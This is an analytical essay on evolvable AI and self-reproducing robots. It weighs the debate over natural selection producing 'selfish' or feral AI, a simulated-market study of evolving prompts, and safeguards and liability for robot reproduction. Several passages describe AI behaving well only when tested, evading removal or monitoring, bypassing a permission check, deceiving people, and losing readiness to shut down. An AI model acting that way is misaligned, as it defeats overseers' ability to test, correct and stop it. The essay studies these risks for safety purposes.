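The calculation assumes that offspring inherit resistance. A copy that survives by luck, for example because the computer's owner is on holiday, has no resistance to pass on. Exact copying would also prevent new resistance from arising, just as it halted evolution in Hintze's language models. But if someone released several versions of a worm, removing copies would still favour the version that was hardest to remove.

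The calculation also assumes that resistance does not slow reproduction. A worm might avoid notice by running only at night, and so make half as many copies between rounds. The resistant share would then rise to about 5, 20 and 56 per cent, instead of 9, 50 and 91. In this example, the resistant share would fall only if resistance cut reproduction by more than 90 per cent. Once people stopped removing copies, though, even a small cut in reproduction would make resistance rarer.

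So the claim holds for a population that already reproduces by itself and passes on variations, but it doesn't establish whether AI systems will form such a population.

### Does the market already select for selfish AI?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thought that competition between companies could produce dangerous AI without any machine escaping human control. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition weakens safety measures. The most influential future AI systems could therefore have selfish tendencies.

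*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) bases the argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and unequal rates of spread. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies release different models, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that nobody wants. The paper's examples of what selection can lead to include lions that kill cubs and viruses whose surface proteins change so that immune systems miss them.

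Hendrycks thought the two steps would reinforce each other, because selfish AI would be more likely to take control from people, and that loss of control would then allow more selfish behaviour. He accepted that altruism sometimes evolves, but argued that AI development doesn't provide the right circumstances for it. He also thought that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition and therefore the selection.

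The argument is weakest where it moves from selection to selfishness. Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. Breakfast cereals meet them without becoming selfish, since recipes vary and companies copy the ones that sell. Meeting the conditions means that a population will change, but the direction depends on what causes some variants to spread.

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), their reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich draw on Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it towards their own ends. Animal breeders can select for docility, and Boudry and Friederich think people are doing the same with AI. But their summary, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger people if they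 reproduced without supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way.

An article on the website Human Progress makes the domestication argument more simply. People decided which models to develop and release, so GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 had defeated other models in the wild. Customers want safe and accurate AI, and companies hurry to fix a chatbot that encourages suicide.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that people select AI for usefulness and submissiveness, which gives it no reason to seek domination. It locates the danger in sycophancy instead. Selecting for agreeableness may produce models that are docile but still do harm. Chatbots that agree with everything have encouraged some users' delusions, and some of these users have become psychotic or killed themselves.

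### Do many breeders make an ecosystem?

*Evolvable AI* included several objections to the domestication argument, and Boudry answered them at length. In July 2026 PNAS published a condensed version of his answer as *Domesticated, not feral*, together with a reply from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry.

Müller and colleagues objected that Boudry and Friederich assumed central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and its users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They thought this looked "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select for docility, but the platforms that later use its AI could select for whatever holds people's attention or gets past filters, and adversaries could select for skill at attacking.

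Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds without central direction, often without realising it. Dogs evolved in many directions because their breeders wanted different things, so having many breeders might make AI less likely to converge on a single dangerous type. If criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies.

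He is right that this is not blind selection. As long as a person must decide to make each new copy, people can stop the process by deciding not to, which was never possible in Tierra. But variety among the breeders is less reassuring than he suggests. If 10,000 people modify an open model and one in a thousand of them breeds it to avoid detection, there will be ten such projects, and one would be enough if its product could then spread by itself.

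Boudry's remark about unconscious breeding also supports his opponents' case. People can select for a trait without wanting it or even noticing it. A customer who always picks the cheapest AI service is choosing on price, but also selects for any traits that go with a low price.

### Does rising ability weaken the breeder's control?

Müller and colleagues had another reason to think that comparisons with farm animals are falsely reassuring. Breeding cows for more milk does not make them better at escaping, but developers breed AI for greater cognitive ability, thereby "closing the very gap that enables human control".

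Boudry answered that making a machine more capable does not make it want to escape. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive to survive or dominate would require either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example doesn't fully answer the objection, because a chess computer gets better only at chess. Developers now want AI agents that can write code and operate computers, and an agent would need the same skills to copy itself. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was far better than the older Claude Opus 4 at breaking into a computer and installing a model there. Boudry's point about motives still stands, since people told those agents to replicate. But motives matter less once a population reproduces by itself, because the variants that can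 evade removal will become common whether or not they have any motive to evade it.

The sides also disagreed about how well breeders can judge what they have bred. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour (its phenotype), and that this will miss rare catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports them. If a system fails badly once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching a failure, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

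Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, conceded that this is a risk, but pointed out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes until recently and judged dogs only by what they could see. This worked well for dogs but badly in Ofria's Avida experiment, where the programs that survived testing replicated slowly only during tests. The difference is that survival in Ofria's experiment depended on the test itself, so selection favoured programs that passed it. An AI company that repeatedly tests models, retrains those that fail and builds on those that pass is in a somewhat similar position, though it can also look inside its models.

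Boudry and his opponents disagree about deception for much the same reason. Müller and colleagues think that AI systems already deceive people and that this gives them leverage. Boudry attributes most of what looks like deception to the models' training on human writing, which makes them continue a story about a rogue AI as readily as a love story. He argues that deception in biology benefits the deceiver or its genes, as when false markings on a moth's wings keep predators away. A deployed language model gets no such benefit, since its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

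He proposed a good test for evolved deception: deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. Floreano's signalling robots passed a test of this sort, but nobody has shown the same for AI models in ordinary use. Boudry adds that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving people, which makes deception a disadvantage. But retraining penalises only the deception that companies catch, so its effect depends heavily on how much they miss.

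### Are decades of computer viruses reassuring?

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He accepts that they would probably be very hard to eradicate, since each attempt would favour the hardiest. But he doesn't think this would end the world. Hackers and defenders have been competing for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, even though some viruses alter their own code to evade antivirus software. Defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. He expects well-behaved AI to help defenders catch feral AI too.

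This record is some comfort, but it mostly reflects people competing with people. Once defenders learned to recognise a virus, somebody usually had to write a new one. Some viruses scramble their own code, but they use a method their author designed, and the scrambling normally changes how the virus looks, not what it can do. We can therefore learn little from this record about software that improves by evolving. However, defenders have been able to repair computers and share what they learn, which would also help against feral AI.

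Müller and colleagues stress that AI could pass on what it learned and improve itself by design rather than wait for lucky mutations. It could therefore adapt much faster than bacteria, though not necessarily faster than a human writer of computer viruses, who also works by design.

Boudry also compares feral AI to parasites, which rarely wipe out their hosts. An AI worm that destroyed the power grid would destroy itself too. But a parasite can kill a great many hosts without driving them to extinction, and smallpox is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated. Robots that could survive without people would be competitors for land and materials rather than parasites, and Boudry himself notes that our ancestors hunted several large animals to extinction. He answers that those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. That is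 reasonable if the domesticated AI is as capable as the feral kind and stays domesticated.

The two sides also disagreed about the comparison with viruses. In April, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated more strictly. Boudry doubted that anyone had known all the routes.

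His original objection seems right about timing. A model that escaped tomorrow would not have gone through generations of selection for spreading. A reader of his essay pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into dogs, and escaped AI might stay fairly docile for the same reason. But this docility would probably not last. Hintze's replicators lost whatever selection did not maintain, and selection would act against a readiness to shut down when asked, because copies that lost it would leave more descendants.

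### Evolution in a simulated market

Most of this dispute relies on analogies with animals and germs, but in October 2026 Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues reported an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They put 20 AI agents in a simulated market for arithmetic. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

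In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for each token the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers' program removed it and picked one of the five most profitable agents as a parent. The model then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation" to make a new agent.

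The agents could not plan for any of this because they had no information about the payments or the bankruptcies, no memory and no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either.

A third, neutral version had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. This version showed the effect of the rewriting alone. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

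| Version | Correct answers, first to last round | Average tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Agents that paid fines became accurate, while those that paid for tokens became brief and nearly useless, although their market did not reward wrong answers. The model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working, so prompts that shortened the writing also reduced accuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. Towards the end, prompts in the market with fines included advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while prompts in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator".

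Selection in the second market was severe. The average agent wrote 309 tokens in the first round and so lost 209 units, a rate that would bankrupt it in five rounds. In eight of the ten runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder. The average agent still lost about 60 units in the last round, so later generations might well have written even less if the experiment had continued.

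The rise in the neutral version varied too much across ten runs to be statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may make prompts more elaborate. If so, selection in the second market counteracted this tendency. Final accuracy in each market differed significantly from the neutral version. Pilgrim and colleagues did not attribute the increase in token use in the market with fines to selection, because it was not significantly different from the neutral version.

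The experiment supports each side on a different point. In the market with fines, people got the trait they paid for, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. In the other market, a simple rule ruined the quality of the answers, which the rule did not mention. Pilgrim and colleagues say the result resembles the selfish behaviour Hendrycks described, since the agents cut their own costs and gave customers useless answers, but no agent was pursuing its own interest.

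This result is not evidence that AI would escape human control. The agents did not copy themselves, and Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic score. The study tested one model on one kind of task, in markets that each priced only one thing. Real customers would presumably stop buying arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more worrying for work that customers can't easily check, such as legal research or medical advice.

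Selection can make language models more or less cooperative, depending on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a game about giving to each other over ten generations, and the more successful half of each generation survived. Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those built on GPT-4o became less cooperative.

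The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao make a related claim in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn about uncontrolled evolution, so they accept the danger and dispute only the reason for it. The market experiment gives some support to the title's claim. Boudry and Friederich tried to show that nobody breeds AI for selfishness, but if selection on one trait can spoil another, that is not enough to show that breeding is safe.

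### What would settle the dispute?

Although the titles suggest more disagreement, both sides think that AI reproducing and evolving in the wild would be dangerous, and that breeding under human control is safer. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Hendrycks differs somewhat because he thinks ordinary competition between companies may be enough to produce selfish AI.

They disagree most about how close the wild case is. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cited experiments by Pan's group and Palisade as evidence that AI can already replicate without explicit prompting and break into computers to do so. This claim is stronger than the one they made in April, and it needs qualifying because Palisade's researchers planted the weaknesses and told the agents to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues acknowledged that evolution had not produced these abilities, but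 said the abilities make ecosystem conditions possible.

They also appealed to the *precautionary principle*, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replied that people have used this principle to oppose nuclear power and genetically modified rice, and that this has led to many deaths and much illness. But he allowed that a narrower principle might apply to true catastrophes, so even this disagreement is partly about how likely a catastrophe is.

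In a letter to PNAS titled *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggested a more precise way to judge how close AI systems are to being able to evolve. They would check each system for five properties that together make an evolutionary loop. Existing systems have some of these properties.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Palisade's Qwen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
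| **Copies itself** | Yes | No, an outside program picks the parents | Yes, when people tell it to |
| **Passes on changes** | Yes | Yes, in the code around the model | Not shown |
| **Source of variation** | Copying errors | Agents edit their own code | Not shown |
| **Source of selection** | Competition for memory and processor time | Scores on programming tests | Not shown |
| **Access to the outside world** | None | A sandbox | An isolated test network |

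An agent with all five properties on the open internet would settle most of the argument about timing. Agents that keep memories and rewrite their own instructions while they work already have two of the properties, inherited changes and variation, if the changes carry over into new copies. The properties do not all have to appear in one program. A person could supply one, for instance by copying whichever agent earned the most money, which would put the population somewhere between breeder and ecosystem conditions.

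Records of attempts to remove AI worms would provide more direct evidence about resistance. If security teams deleted most copies of a worm and the survivors' descendants were harder to delete, although nobody had rewritten them, that would be selection for escape. Researchers could measure it as they measure resistance in bacteria. If criminals had instead written each new version, Boudry's comparison with ordinary computer viruses would hold.

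The disagreement about ability is easier to study in a laboratory. Researchers could breed agents for skill at useful tasks, as Pilgrim and colleagues bred them for low cost, and record how reliably each generation accepted correction and shut down when asked. They could then test whether controllability is correlated with skill. Müller and colleagues predict that controllability will fall as skill rises, while Boudry's chess computers suggest that it need not change.

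## How could reproduction be kept under human control, and who would be responsible?

Both sides in the dispute over evolvable AI think evolution is safer when people decide which machines reproduce. Most proposals for robots try to keep that decision with people. Some do this by controlling something outside the robots, such as the place where they are built, and others by building a limit into the robots themselves. Robots pass a built-in limit on to their offspring, so it can change from one generation to the next.

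### A central facility with an off switch

Eiben and colleagues would let robots reproduce only in one or a few centres, where printers and robot arms build the offspring. Staff could count the robots, cap the number made each day and test each one before releasing it. They could also use a "kill switch" to stop all reproduction, and evolution with it. Ellery and Eiben noted in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* (2019) that robots already released would keep working, so people would still have to round up any dangerous ones, but their number could not grow.

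The robots could escape this control only by finding another way to reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues call the "Jurassic Park scenario" and consider very unlikely. That seems right as long as robots cannot make motors and chips. Control is more likely to fail because people open more reproduction centres, either when a competitor copies the design or when the owner wants more robots.

Central production also prevents exponential growth, which is the main attraction of self-replication. In Ellery's plan for the Moon, each machine makes two copies per generation, which gives about two million machines after 13 generations. A centre that built ten a day would need nearly 550 years to make as many. Ellery and Eiben therefore rejected central production as impractical, although Eiben and colleagues put it first on their list two years later. The two papers concern different machines. A lunar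 industry needs enormous numbers of them, while a flooded mine needs only a few dozen robots that can adapt to it. People who want rapid growth will be the most tempted to do without a central facility, even though fast-multiplying robots would most need that control.

### Withholding an ingredient

Ellery's plan to withhold salt is meant for machines that reproduce by themselves. Without the sodium and chlorine in salt from Earth, the lunar machines could not make silicone plastics, clear glass or certain magnets for their motors. Ellery and Eiben add that people could also cut off the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material near the Moon's south pole. Without these elements, the machines would have no tool steel, ferrite magnets or cathodes for their vacuum tubes.

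Withholding an ingredient can stop robots from reproducing only where that ingredient is scarce. Ellery and Eiben say that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and it would be hopeless beside an ocean on Earth. Computer chips are the closest thing to a scarce ingredient on Earth, at least for robots that can't salvage them from other machines.

Recycling could also weaken the switch. Ellery and Eiben want robots to scavenge the "carcasses" of failed designs, because an evolving population would otherwise waste a lot of material. But robots that recovered the scarce elements from dead machines could replace them one for one. The population would stop growing but continue to evolve, and selection would favour designs that needed less of those elements.

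### Copying without errors

Ellery and Eiben's main defence against evolution is to copy each machine's plan so accurately that selection has almost no variation to work on. The simplest method is to store the plan several times and go by the majority. If each bit has a probability p of being wrong after copying, and errors are independent, a machine with three copies gets a bit wrong only when at least two of them fail:

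3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p².

Ellery and Eiben give one error in a million bits as typical of spacecraft communications, and suggest storing five copies. For a plan of a million bits and two million machines, storing five copies instead of one makes a very large difference to the number of errors.

| Copies of the plan | Chance that a given bit is wrong | Machines with a new error, out of two million |
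|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in a million | About 1.3 million |
| Three | 3 in a trillion | About 6 |
| Five | 1 in 100 quadrillion | Almost certainly none |

Real errors may not be independent. A burst of radiation could damage all five copies, or the circuit that compares them could develop a fault. More efficient codes can correct errors with less storage, but Ellery and Eiben accept that these methods may slow evolution rather than end it.

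They would also give each lineage a counter that stops reproduction after a set number of generations, much as human cells stop dividing after a certain number of divisions. A machine that lost its counter would out-reproduce all the others, so the counter needs particularly good protection against errors. They would fix the weights in the robots' controllers to prevent learning, but this is awkward in practice because printed circuits vary slightly and their weights need some adjustment after manufacture.

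These measures don't help people who want their robots to evolve. Ellery and Eiben considered steering evolution by choosing what to reward, but they doubted that anyone could do so fully. They argued that partial control is worse than none because it gives an "illusion of control". This is a fair warning about a safeguard that leads people to release robots they would otherwise have kept in the laboratory, but it is too strong as a general rule, since vaccinating part of a population still saves lives.

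### Inspection, recorders and forecasts

People can read a robot's genotype before its body exists, which gives robots an advantage over animals. Eiben and colleagues suggest logging every genotype and its ancestry, testing each one for safety before the centre builds the robot, and destroying any that fail. An inspector could easily reject a robot that was too heavy or had a cutting tool. Behaviour is much harder to judge from a genotype, because evolved controllers are hard to interpret.

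The centre could therefore also test the finished robots. But robots might evolve to behave well only when tested, as Ofria's Avida programs did. Varying the tests would help, as would rechecking robots after they have worked outside for a while.

Eiben and colleagues think robots are more likely to escape monitoring than to escape the centre. The robots might evolve to stop sharing their operating data, for example if staff removed badly behaved robots and those that shared no data survived. Eiben and colleagues propose a compulsory data recorder in every robot, like the flight recorder in an aircraft. If the centre fits the recorder, no mutation can remove it. But the recorder would mostly help people understand an accident afterwards, and only if somebody recovered it and studied the data.

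Simulations might give earlier warning. Eiben and colleagues admit that nobody can currently predict how robots will evolve in the real world, and that some of what emerges may be unpredictable in principle. But they point out that forecasts of weather and epidemics are useful without being right in every detail. With the signalling robots, for example, an engineer could have learned from twenty simulated runs that robots might signal at either the food or the poison, but not which would happen in the next run. Such forecasts would also be harder to check than weather forecasts, which can be tested every day, because nobody has yet watched a population of robots reproduce and evolve outdoors.

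The last proposal is to build in values, so that robots do not seek to reproduce outside the centre. Eiben and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but warn against relying on it alone, because the values could also change as the robots evolve. They want a way to combine fixed values with adaptable bodies and behaviour, and to check that each new robot still has the values, but nobody has such a method. A simple rule in a part of the software that never mutates might be feasible, though it would be more like a restriction on behaviour than a value.

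### Keeping pace with a changing population

Eiben and colleagues compare controlling evolving robots to an arms race, in which people have to keep adjusting the safeguards as the robots change. A car factory can fix a safety problem once because its cars do not change. The selection for resistance described earlier also applies here.

People may grow fond of the robots they are supposed to control. If robots happened to evolve big eyes or pleasant sounds, their owners might give them extra energy, let them reproduce or refuse to switch them off. Such features would spread even if no robot intended to manipulate anyone. Dogs probably owe some of their appeal to a similar process. The danger is greatest when one person decides which individual robots reproduce. Affection has less influence on a limit agreed in advance, such as a maximum population, although people can still vote to raise it.

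### Tracking and tracing

People usually need some control over an outcome before anyone can fairly hold them responsible for it. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out when people still have *meaningful human control* over a machine that nobody is steering. They proposed two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system behaves in line with human values and interests.
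- *Tracing*: someone can trace its behaviour back to at least one person who understands how the system works and why its actions matter morally.

Eiben and colleagues would add that people should be able to monitor the process, as they follow a parcel in the post.

Suppose a company breeds robots to gather stone, and a tenth-generation robot pulls down somebody's garden wall. If the company selects robots only for the amount of stone they bring back, the process does not track human interests. It would track them better if complaints stopped the robot's whole family from reproducing, so that later generations left walls alone. Maternowska (2023), in *Dylematy etyczne związane z ewolucją robotów* ("Ethical dilemmas related to the robot evolution"), explains that tracking applies to the whole system of machines, people and organisations, so the system can meet this requirement even if one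 robot misbehaves.

Tracing is harder. The company might have records of the robot's complete ancestry, but those wouldn't show why it attacked the wall. The engineers who wrote the rules for mutation never saw this design, and the inspector who did probably could not tell what its controller would do near a wall. Eiben and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet this condition, and hope that studying it will help.

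They are more confident about tracking, which they think a central facility and good forecasts would largely ensure. This seems optimistic, because the forecasts do not exist and a facility could count robots without controlling them.

A company could try to keep responsibility traceable by requiring a named person to approve each generation and building only what that person understands. That would be slow, and if the approval became a formality, the signatory would be much like Sparrow's officer, blamed for something no one could control. If robots reproduce in the wild, the only human decision left to trace may be the release of the first ones.

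### Blame and liability

Maternowska uses a classification by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who argue that AI can leave four gaps in responsibility. In the case of the garden wall, there may be nobody who intended or could have foreseen the damage, and nobody who can explain it to the wall's owner. The public may be unable to examine the choices that a private company's engineers made. The engineers may never have thought that preventing such damage was their job. Better records would help people explain the damage, and clear duties would help engineers understand that they are responsible for preventing it, even if nobody was to blame for this wall.

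The gap in blame is not entirely new. Maternowska notes that companies and bureaucracies can also cause harm for which no individual is at fault. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, thought society had to either give up machines that learn, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

The law can also hold someone liable without proof of fault. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive does this for defective products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale when they judge whether it is defective.

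Product liability law should work fairly well for robots from a central facility, since whoever runs the facility would probably count as their manufacturer, but it is a poor fit for robots born in the wild. Nobody sold them, so an injured person might have to argue that an ancestor was defective because it could have dangerous descendants. Claims also normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market. If the robots produced a new generation every year, the maker of the original robots could be free of liability by about the tenth generation.

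An older English rule is closer to the case of escaped robots. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the judges made the mill owner pay without finding him personally negligent. The rule covers people who bring something onto their land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes. Later courts narrowed it, partly by requiring that the type of damage be foreseeable. After decades of warnings about robots that multiply, an owner would struggle to argue that such damage was unforeseeable.

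### Might evolved robots deserve protection?

Eiben and colleagues also consider the opposite problem, protecting evolving robots from people. They say people might come to see such robots as a form of life because the robots reproduce, which the paper treats as the crucial difference between living and non-living things, and because they are products of evolution rather than only of human design. People might then feel obligations towards them, as they do towards whales and dogs, and ask whether using the kill switch means turning off a machine or killing a living being.

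The ability to reproduce and evolve is a weak reason to think people owe robots anything. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, and hardly anyone objects to antibiotics. Most people care about dogs because dogs can suffer, and neither reproduction nor evolution shows that a robot can. A stronger case would need evidence that the robots had experiences of some kind. But people also value species for their own sake, and some might want to preserve an unusual population of robots for similar reasons.

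The argument is more plausible as a prediction about how people will feel, and those feelings would be enough to delay a shutdown. The conflict would be milder if the switch stopped only reproduction, since the existing robots could then work until they wore out. Ellery and Eiben also note that a machine that copies itself without errors may not count as alive if life requires the capacity for Darwinian evolution, so a safeguard against evolution might remove one reason for protecting the robots.

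### Rules and commitments in late 2026

The oldest rules specifically about replicators come from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded. Its guidelines on molecular nanotechnology, published in 2000 and revised in 2006, are voluntary. The 2000 version states that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and it discourages evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems. It recommends making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, and encrypting their plans so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan. Ellery and Eiben's proposals closely resemble these, except that they would correct copying errors rather than let them scramble the plan.

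In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The wording concerns what systems are able to do, so Pan and colleagues could reasonably argue that AI had already crossed this line when their agents copied themselves onto computers the researchers provided. But this is open to dispute because the researchers had given both approval and help. The red lines have no legal force.

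The UN talks on autonomous weapons do not address reproduction. The draft text of December 2025 covers weapons that select and attack targets. Its rules would apply to a self-copying weapon as to any other, but they would not limit how many copies it made. The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing reproduction. Its preamble mentions models that make copies of themselves among the risks that deserve attention, and the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, though it does not ban self-replication.

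AI companies once gave self-replication more prominence in their safety rules than they do now. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a threshold that would require stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed the threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt only further tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the abilities it had originally considered justified stricter safeguards.

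The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 has four thresholds, and none is about replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and one concerns misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) that is in a position to commit serious sabotage. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December. A model that copied itself out of the company would presumably fall under the sabotage threshold, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sandboxing and security for model weights among the controls for that risk. However, the policy covers only Anthropic's own models, so it does not restrict the Chinese open-weight model used by the worm that Zhou and Freeman tested at Anthropic.

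OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "autonomous replication and adaptation", which it defines as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI made this a research category rather than one of the three tracked categories, which can block a model's release. It thought it had not yet worked out well enough how replication would cause such harm, and planned to move replication to the tracked list as that work matured.

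The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that models were already close to autonomous replication. He thought it was a mistake to defend only against dangers that someone can spell out in advance. This criticism is persuasive for replication, because a company might work out how the copies could do harm only after they are running on other people's computers, when it can no longer recall them.

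OpenAI's rules on hacking may fill part of the gap. Its definition of autonomous replication leaves out abilities that another tracked category covers, so an agent that spread by breaking into computers would count mainly as a cybersecurity risk. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the highest level in the cybersecurity category, which requires stronger safeguards. The announcement still referred readers to the April 2025 framework, although Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way. In May, OpenAI (2026) had also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements and covers loss of control more generally.

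These company rules mostly concern what a single model can do. In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed also assessing whether a system can "become a lineage", and making its release depend on the result. Developers of powerful agents would record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. Agents would not be allowed to obtain cloud computers by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

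Records of descent would be useful even for agents that never leave a company's servers. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, scores well and saves the trick as a reusable skill. A model trained on that agent's work may then learn the same trick, so deleting the original skill no longer solves the problem. Gong and colleagues propose having someone independent approve each lasting change and keeping enough history to find and repair everything derived from a bad change.

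Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they list prohibitions and requirements and give no scale for how close a system is to evolving. An auditor could still check several of these fairly easily, such as whether an agent can rent a server without anyone's approval. The proposal works best for companies that run agents on their own computers. If people have already downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can revoke the signature, but the copies will keep running.
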